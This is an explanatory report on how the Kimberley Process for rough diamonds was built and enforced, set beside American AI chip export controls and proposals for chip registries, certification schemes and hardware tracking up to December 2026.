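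The Security Council could have made the scheme compulsory for every UN member, but chose only to endorse it. It adopted resolution 1459 unanimously on 28 January 2003, in a meeting that lasted two minutes, according to the United Nations (2003). The resolution "strongly supports" the scheme and encourages participants to improve it. This gave the scheme the political backing of the Council, whose own diamond bans had been widely evaded. Because the resolution was not binding, it could not bring the American law into force, so the White House relied on the WTO waiver.

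### Why a country would join

No government had to join, so the closed trading rule had to make staying out expensive. For example, a hypothetical country that exports $100 million of rough diamonds a year at a 5 percent profit margin earns $5 million. Joining the scheme would cost it $1 million a year for officials, certificates and inspections.

Let *s* be the share of the country's exports that members of the scheme normally buy. If the country stays outside, it loses those sales and earns 5(1 − *s*) million dollars. If it joins and members buy everything it produces, it earns 5 − 1 = 4 million. The country therefore earns more by joining when 4 is greater than 5(1 − *s*), which happens when members normally buy more than a fifth of its exports (*s* > 0.2).

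This result assumes that the country cannot smuggle diamonds to members or find new buyers elsewhere for the stones members refuse, and that its prices and margin stay the same. The most important assumption is that members will buy all of its diamonds after it joins, because the scheme also bars members from selling to non-members, so the country would have to give up its customers outside. If members buy only what they bought before, the country earns 5*s* − 1 million dollars inside the scheme, and joining pays only when members make up more than three fifths of its market.

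| Members' share of the country's market | Profit outside the scheme | Profit inside, if members buy everything | Profit inside, if members buy no more than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5 million | $4.0 million | –$0.5 million |
| 20% | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $0 |
| 40% | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 60% | $2.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 90% | $0.5 million | $4.0 million | $3.5 million |

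Smuggling weakens the incentive to join. If the country could smuggle half of its blocked exports to members at the same margin, the lower threshold would rise from 20 to 40 percent. If it could smuggle four fifths of them, joining would never increase its profit. Low margins also weaken the incentive, since at a margin of 1 percent the cost of compliance would take the country's entire profit. A real government would also consider the taxes and jobs that depend on diamonds, which would usually make it more willing to join.

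Any such group is hardest to start, because few countries belong at first and outsiders lose little. The Kimberley scheme mostly avoided this problem because its negotiators already represented "practically all international trade in rough diamonds", in the EU regulation's words. The group was well past both thresholds, and a country outside it would have had almost no lawful customers. The EU also suspended its import and export controls until the participants had agreed on a common starting date. On paper, this resolved the old fear in Antwerp that dealers would leave for a less strict city.

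The example shows why a government would want to be a member. A member could sell rough diamonds to other members whether or not its controls worked, and weak controls cost less than good ones. The scheme therefore needed a way to check its members' controls, but the core document provided very few.

### The first exclusions

Global Witness counted 64 participating governments in January 2003 (ReliefWeb, 2003). Many were still setting up their controls, and the ban on trade with non-members was due to take full effect on 1 February. The scheme's core document has no procedure for testing applicants' controls or expelling a participant.

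The participants partly corrected this at their first annual meeting, or plenary, in Johannesburg that April, by setting up a Participation Committee to check whether each government had the laws the scheme required. Governments that could not show such laws came off the list later that year. The list had at first included any government that volunteered, but now each had to pass at least a basic test, much as the campaigners had asked during the negotiations.

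Burkina Faso had adopted the scheme at Interlaken, despite evidence that its president had protected UNITA's diamond sales, but it did not keep its place on the list. Togo, whose president the UN panel had also accused, did become a participant. Checking laws was easier than judging a government's past conduct and far less likely to start a diplomatic quarrel. But a government that had helped smugglers could still pass if it had the right legislation.

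The participants acted against a government already on the list when they removed the Republic of the Congo, also called Congo-Brazzaville. The country mined few diamonds, yet Belgium had recorded large imports from it in the 1990s. A review mission went there in mid-2004 and found that the government could not account for the origin of large quantities of diamonds it was exporting. That July, Canada, which held the chair, announced the country's removal from the list, to which it returned in 2007.

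Congo-Brazzaville's removal from the scheme was a penalty that the Security Council had never imposed on any of UNITA's helpers. Other countries' laws already banned diamonds from non-participants, so nobody needed to pass a resolution or freeze an account. But removal was more reliable at stopping the government's official exports than at stopping the diamonds themselves, because dealers could still carry stones across the river to Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and try to get certificates there.

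It was also an unusually easy case because the discrepancy was large, the country accounted for little of the lawful trade, and no major participant had much reason to defend it. The participants suspended the Central African Republic after rebels took power there in 2013, and the UK Government welcomed its full readmission in *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). Neither country had the economic weight of Russia or the United States.

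### What changed from the sanctions

| | UN sanctions on UNITA's diamonds, 1998–2002 | Kimberley scheme, from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Angolan diamonds without a government certificate | All rough diamonds from non-participants, and any without a valid certificate |
| Legal force | Binding on every UN member under Chapter VII | A recommendation that participants put into national law |
| Investigators | Outside experts who published their findings | Review missions by other participants, with the consent of the country concerned |
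| Penalties for traders | Whatever national law provided, often nothing | Confiscation, fines or prison under national law |
| Penalties for governments | The Council threatened sanctions but imposed none | Removal from the list and loss of the lawful trade |
| Duration | The Council ended them after the war | No end date, with periodic reviews |

The scheme had less force in international law than the Security Council's sanctions, but it covered far more of the trade. Smugglers could no longer avoid needing a certificate by claiming their diamonds came from a country other than Angola. The Council also had to adopt a new resolution for each war, while the scheme's border checks were already in place when a new rebel group started selling diamonds.

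The greatest loss was independent investigation. The UN panel had even published a government's refusal to let it inspect an airport. Under the scheme, a review mission's report goes to the chair and the government concerned, then to a restricted section of the scheme's website. The scheme can collect better statistics than the UN panel had, but its rules would not have allowed a report as embarrassing to governments as the Fowler Report.

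The harm from that change depends on whose conduct is in question. Governments have good reason to expose rebels who steal their diamonds, and importing countries have some reason to expose a small exporter whose figures make no sense. Governments have much less reason to let others investigate their own armies and officials.

### A definition that covers only rebels

The core document defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that "rebel movements or their allies" use to pay for conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". It links this definition to Security Council resolutions that are in effect and to the General Assembly's resolution of December 2000. The Council's ban on uncertified Angolan diamonds had ended three weeks before the scheme opened.

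Customs checks cover all rough diamonds, because every one needs a certificate, but participants promise to keep out of the trade only those that meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. A government's exports can still qualify for certificates even if it sells diamonds to pay for a war or its soldiers kill people to take over a diamond field.

This one-sidedness goes back to the 1998 ban, when the Security Council wanted to cut off UNITA's income without cutting off the Angolan government's. In the Clean Diamond Trade Act, the U.S. Congress found that both "rebels and state actors" had used diamond money to fund violence. But the Act enforces the scheme's certificates, so it doesn't block a government's own diamonds if they have the right papers.

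In 2008 Zimbabwe's security forces killed diggers while taking control of the Marange diamond fields. Because no rebel movement was involved, diamonds from Marange did not fit the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. The participants restricted Zimbabwe's exports for a time because its controls were poor, but later let them resume. Global Witness, whose 1998 report on Angola's diamonds had done much to bring the scheme about, left it in December 2011.

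The same problem arose with Russia, one of the world's largest diamond producers, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The UK Government accused Russia of having "again abused the rules around consensus" at the November 2024 plenary to stop participants from discussing the war's implications for the trade. *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called this the third year in a row that the plenary had failed to address the subject. Since the scheme could not act, the EU and the other G7 members banned Russian diamonds themselves. The EU also planned a separate system to trace stones and verify their origin.

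In that case, consensus protected Russia from even a discussion of its conduct. A vote would have made it easier to act against Russia, but it might also have driven out a country that supplies a large share of the world's rough diamonds. The remaining members would then have had to give up those diamonds or break the ban on trading with non-members. That ban hurts a small exporter that is excluded, but when the exporter is large, it also hurts the remaining members.

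### The plenaries of 2025 and 2026

Governments had tried to widen the definition before. A three-year review ended without agreement in New Delhi in 2019, according to IDEX Online's December 2026 article *WDC Chief*. In 2022 the president of the World Diamond Council warned delegates in Botswana that another failure was "not an option", but the definition did not change.

The prospects for expanding the definition of conflict diamonds looked better in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording that the World Diamond Council said had broad support. According to the trade magazine Jeweller, the expanded definition discussed that year covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It would have removed the requirement that the violence come from a rebel movement, but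 it would still have excluded state forces.

The United Arab Emirates, which campaigners had once cited as an example of a country the scheme should not admit without checks, chaired the plenary in Dubai that November. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025), the chair, Bin Sulayem, noted that the week included the scheme's first ministerial meeting since Interlaken. The five days of talks still ended in deadlock. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the EU among those that wanted the definition of conflict diamonds to include state armed forces. The African producers replied that this went beyond the scheme's purpose and would politicise the scheme. They also saw it as a threat to state sovereignty.

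Both positions had some merit. Omitting state forces would have left out some of the worst violence connected with diamonds, and governments might then have treated the matter as settled for years. But African producers had reason to worry about a rule that could put their main export at risk whenever other governments condemned their soldiers' conduct. The participants did not adopt even the narrower change, which was the worst result for anyone concerned about mercenaries and militias. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, which represents campaign groups in the scheme, said vetoes had come from all sides.

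The EU's diplomatic service regretted the outcome of the Dubai meeting and insisted that diamond revenue should never fund conflicts of any kind (EEAS, *Kimberley Process*, 2025). The meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). India eventually took the post.

At the opening of the next plenary, in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, World Diamond Council president Ronnie VanderLinden asked for "a decision on two words", meaning "conflict diamond". The meeting ended on 4 December with the definition unchanged. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement. The Civil Society Coalition said participants could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war.

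The plenary made four administrative decisions, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Two concerned the budget and funding of the secretariat, a small permanent office in Botswana that the scheme did not have at its launch. Another set out how the scheme continues when there is no vice-chair, and the fourth chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, and 54 participants submitted annual reports for 2025. Its members have kept taking part and filing reports for more than two decades, although they cannot agree on which diamonds the scheme should exclude.

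Ghana takes over as chair in 2027, and the World Diamond Council plans to ask it to reopen the talks on the definition. Any new wording will again need the consent of every participant, including Russia.

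## Controls on AI chips in 2026 and proposals for a members-only chip trade

The main controls on AI chips are American export licences, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. AI chips have no equivalent of the Kimberley scheme, whose members refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. Since 2023, however, several researchers have proposed an international arrangement in which a country would have to regulate AI to an agreed standard before it could buy the chips.

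### What AI chips are and who makes them

Training or running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. AI chips do many of these calculations at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally developed for video games. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Data centres link thousands of such chips to work on a single AI model.

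Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia has no factories of its own and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that many steps of this supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

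A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, but somebody has to manufacture and ship every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators focus on computing power: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to chips, and computation can be counted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-2.

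Chip controls are useful only as long as the most capable models need the most computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

### American export controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, aimed mainly at China. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and goods for supercomputers and chip factories, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a customer in Asia may still need an American licence.

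In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing requirements. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 news organisations reported that the Commerce Department had drafted another worldwide licensing rule, but the department withdrew it.

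Meanwhile the department had made some sales to China easier. Before January 2026 it refused licences to send advanced chips there by default. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. An exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to avoid giving banned organisations remote access to the chips.

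A licence does not guarantee a sale. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips had brought in 2.4 billion dollars there in the previous quarter.

A Chinese company can also operate outside China, so the controls depend on a customer's headquarters as well as the delivery address. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But a Chinese company could rent time on someone else's chips instead of buying its own.

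### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The bureau dealt with renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its press release, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. To calculate this figure for a chip, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each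 operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its chips among several linked buildings. The rule also covers a data centre that bought chips for a permitted purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Those already renting them out this way have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau claims some earlier rentals of this kind also needed a licence, but Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's legal assertions contestable.

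The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt, but their suppliers must file reports on them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with a base in Malaysia, who objected that this could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but he supported the extra checks if they kept out bad buyers.

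Under these rules, the US government bases access to chips on the destination, the customer's nationality and the risk that the chips will end up in China, not on how a country regulates AI. A buyer in an allied country with no AI regulation can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian company that follows strict safety rules.

### The Chip Security Act and two related bills

An export licence authorises a sale but does not show where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require companies to monitor advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips.

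In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both positions may be right if the association meant all chipmakers and Nvidia meant only its own products. But the association's objection is less convincing now that Nvidia has announced a location requirement for some customers.

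Reports of the bill's progress differ mainly because the bill moved quickly. In July lawmakers tried to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections. In mid-November the three measures were still under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

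*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval had been the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was cleared for inclusion in the defence bill but was not law. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final package, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but a similar export measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

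The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would limit sales of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Because the MATCH Act affects factories as well as chips, it could slow China's efforts to replace American products with its own.

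### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that have reached China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range this wide is realistic because successful smuggling leaves few public records, and researchers have to work from court cases, press investigations and what sellers claim to have.

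At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed regret and told the committee's chairman that computers containing Nvidia's chips were "being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time Huang had acknowledged such smuggling into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

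Huang said Nvidia had neither knowingly diverted its technology nor broken export controls. The company is investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, smuggled chips, but it has found no proof of this, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating.

The testimony therefore confirms that smuggling happens but reveals little about its scale. Senators pressed Huang about the number of diverted chips, among other matters, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In an opening statement printed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott complained about both smuggled chips and Chinese developers remotely using chips in Southeast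 Asia. Remote use gives a developer computing power without moving any hardware, and before November its legality was less clear. An estimate of smuggled chips excludes remote use, so it understates how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can use.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, sets out the idea of conditional access. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws). The organization would set minimum standards for AI regulation and check whether each government had adopted and enforced them. Governments would remain responsible for supervising the companies on their territory.

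The model comes partly from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee airline safety, and countries can restrict flights by airlines from a state with poor oversight. This gives airlines a reason to want their own governments to regulate properly. Under the AI proposal, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries, and certification could require a government to apply both bans.

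The import ban would be harder to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether an uncertified company's AI helped design it. A chip export ban covers a physical product from a few suppliers, which helps explain why later proposals concentrate on chips.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes combining certification with the existing American controls. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check how governments regulate the most powerful AI systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield compares the agreement with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept inspections and give up nuclear weapons but keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

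National regulation would come first. Governments already ask some developers to report training runs above a certain size, often 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield expects this to develop into risk assessments, audits of data centres and perhaps official approval before training starts. The international agency would harmonise these rules and monitor whether governments applied them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so members would get more than permission to buy hardware.

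Tracking would develop in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identification number and an entry in a registry. Companies would then record every change of ownership, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of chips were at their recorded locations. Chips might later have built-in security features. The agreement would expand only after that, to reinforce the agency's wider monitoring of AI development.

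The random audits would save a great deal of work. Suppose that a company claims to have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. If inspectors pick 60 registry entries at random and ask to see those chips, each has about a 95 percent chance of still being there. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

So 60 checks would catch the company about 95% of the time, but they could cover only chips that had been registered.

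An import ban would also take time to hurt an uncertified country, which could keep using the chips it already had but would lose access to newer generations and replacements. Companies there might rent computing power from certified countries, so members would need something like the American remote-access rule. Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades to build.

### The MIRI draft

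The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI wants to stop the development of such systems, whereas the other two proposals would let the development of powerful AI continue under supervision. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much, by Belfield's figure.

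To enforce the limit, members would have to gather their AI chips into declared data centres. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including those at many university departments. A technical body created by the members would monitor these sites and check how the chips were being used. It would also track new chips from the factory through testing and sale to installation in a declared data centre.

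Under the draft agreement, members would generally not sell AI chips or the machines for making them to countries outside it. Outsiders that still tried to build superhuman AI could also face sanctions and, ultimately, force.

The hardest part would be finding the chips that companies had sold before the agreement began. Monitoring a few factories could account for new production, but existing chips are spread across many countries and not all their owners appear in any official record. A registry that started late could miss exactly the hardware that someone wanted to hide. The proposals differ a good deal in how much tracking they need:

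| Proposal | Who checks | What outsiders lose | How members track chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and co-authors, 2023 | An international organisation certifies countries | Sales of AI-related goods to members, and possibly access to chips | Mainly through national regulators and export controls |
| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency certifies each country's regulation | Imports of the most advanced chips | Registry, ownership records and random audits, with features on the chip later |
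| MIRI, November 2025 | A technical body monitors members' chips and data centres directly | Chips and chipmaking equipment | From the factory to a declared data centre, with checks on use |

### Tracking tools in use today

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, introduced in 2025, already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers to check that their chips are where they should be.

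According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data from the servers and the time that signals take to travel. The signal timing limits how far away a chip can be. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres. It cannot be in Beijing, because a reply from there would take at least 43 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since the network may just have been busy.

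The server must also verify that the right chip answered. Each chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign its reply. As long as the key stays secret, an ordinary computer nearby can't answer in the chip's place.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, and it may not be enough to identify the country near a border, such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

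Chips will send no replies if their owners do not install the software. Nvidia can treat a missing reply as a warning only if it knows which chips should be reporting, so location checks work much better alongside a registry. No international registry of AI chips exists, although keeping one would not require any new technology.

### Tools that still need research

Ansari's study of April 2026 sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Its four ratings run from "currently deployable", for working systems or prototypes, through "near-term", for methods that need only engineering, and "requires R&D", for plausible ideas without a working prototype, to "speculative". These are some of the ratings for monitoring:

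| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Misses privately owned data centres and work split among companies |
| Identifying AI training from patterns of computer activity | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term against evasion | Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work |
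| Checking cloud customers' identities | Near-term | A customer can divide its work among several companies |
| Measuring a data centre's electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other scientific computing also uses a great deal of power |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D | No working prototype secure enough for this purpose |

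The method of identifying training from activity patterns was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. An inspector checking a hostile government's data centre could not rely on that figure.

Counting operations on the chip would be more useful for enforcing a limit on training. In one design, small circuits spread across the chip would hold an allowance that falls with each authorised calculation, like a prepaid electricity meter. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 circuits would occupy only about half a percent of an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a protected case would monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip. This processor would be easier to shield from tampering, but the whole system would fail if someone defeated it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the AI chip.

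The H100 already has counters that record its operations. Engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's control software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. They may still be good enough for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

The tools an international agreement would need most are among the least developed. They include secure counters, cryptographic proof that a company trained a model as it claimed, and chips that enforce limits themselves. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had begun in April 2026, that point would come in late 2031 at the earliest, and data centres in the 2030s might still contain many older chips without counters.

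Chips may not need to be tamper-proof. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows inspectors when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals on nuclear equipment do. A government that broke a seal would at least have to explain why. But inspectors would need access to the hardware, and the chips would need to include the new features. Adding those features is easiest to arrange while a few companies still control production, and Ansari warns that this period may end at about the time the features are ready.

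## Which steps of the diamond path could be repeated for AI chips

Researchers looking for a model for chip agreements have mostly studied arms control. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so do parts of the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and exports of military technology, but does not include the Kimberley scheme. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of that scheme with AI hardware, so the comparisons below are inferences from the two histories unless they come from a named source.

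The argument for repeating the diamond path is that a leaking ban, once a trusted investigation exposes it, can push sellers and buyers into a club that outsiders then have to join. With diamonds this took less than five years, but it depended on conditions that AI chips only partly meet:

| Condition | Rough diamonds around 2000 | AI chips in 2026 | Do chips meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed target | A rebel movement that no government openly defended | China, which has a Security Council veto | No |
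| A body able to investigate and name | A UN panel with members from rival powers | American prosecutors, journalists and researchers | Partly |
| Few points through which the good passes | Antwerp and De Beers | A few factories, but many data centres that rent out chips | Yes for making chips, no for using them |
| Goods that can be told apart | Hardly possible for river stones | Serial numbers and cryptographic keys, but no international registry | Yes, once a registry exists |
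| An industry open to public pressure | Very open, because it sold an image | Open mainly to pressure from lawmakers | Partly |
| All large producers inside | Nearly all | China makes its own chips | No |
| A good whose importance lasts | Yes, for two decades | Yes for the most advanced AI, less and less for any fixed level of ability | Partly |

### A target that nobody defended

In 1998, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted to ban UNITA's uncertified diamonds. UNITA had no seat at the United Nations, and the governments that helped it did so in secret. When the Fowler Report named them, they denied the charges, and none argued that UNITA had a right to sell diamonds.

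American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, which openly rejects them and can veto any UN Security Council resolution. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* quotes China's objection to Washington "overstretching the concept of national security". The controls also do not bind traders inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. By contrast, an Antwerp dealer who bought UNITA's stones in 1999 was breaking European law, even if the authorities rarely enforced it.

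A worldwide rule would therefore need a different target, probably a kind of conduct, such as training very powerful AI without agreed safety checks. Governments already share some common ground. More than 20 of them, including the American and Chinese, acknowledged the risks of advanced AI at a 2023 summit in Britain, as Wasil and colleagues note. But dangerous AI is much harder to define than UNITA. The MIRI draft deals with this by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superhuman AI. Resolution 1173 similarly banned every Angolan diamond without a certificate, so nobody had to prove which ones were UNITA's.

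A presumption like that is easy to adopt against a rebel army that has no part in writing the rules. An AI agreement would restrain the same governments and companies that have to accept it, so this is the condition that chips are furthest from meeting.

### Investigators whom both sides would believe

American prosecutors can compel evidence, which the UN's investigators never could. Defendants can also challenge that evidence in court, which the governments named in the Fowler Report could not do. In May, Fortune (2026) described a growing list of smuggling cases. In the largest, according to Epoch AI, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Much of the evidence in such cases has not yet come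 before a court.

The nearest private counterpart to the Panel of Experts is C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in seven months, for 1.7 million dollars. It also traced 50 shipments, worth 13.4 million dollars, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The purchases and shipments total about 15 million dollars, less than 1 percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS acknowledges that its count almost certainly misses most of the trade. Public records can reveal the routes chips take, as Global Witness's research did for diamonds in 1998, but they give little indication of how many chips take them.

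Beijing would not see either the prosecutors or C4ADS as neutral. A Chinese national sat on the UN Panel, but China could now veto a similar panel on chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, acknowledges that rivals may struggle to find any auditor they all trust. American investigators can still embarrass companies and put smugglers in prison, but they are much less likely to persuade a government that regards the controls as illegitimate.

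Other arms-control cases suggest that insiders would matter as much as inspectors. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, before international inspectors confirmed it. UNITA's officers gave the Panel similar inside information. For AI, the insiders would be engineers and data-centre staff. The UN's advisers list whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims.

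### Bottlenecks at the factory and in the cloud

Diamonds started with thousands of diggers, passed through a few dealers and then spread out to cutters and shops. The bottleneck was in Antwerp, so officials could look for UNITA's stones only after UNITA had been paid. AI chips pass through their bottleneck at the start, when they are manufactured. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and officials could register each chip there before anyone could divert it.

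Alleged chip smuggling is also concentrated in a few large cases. The main diversion allegations that Epoch AI lists involve chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of that. Neither allegation is proven, and large schemes may be easier to discover than small ones. Still, a few thorough audits of the biggest buyers could probably have uncovered more than thousands of checks at airports.

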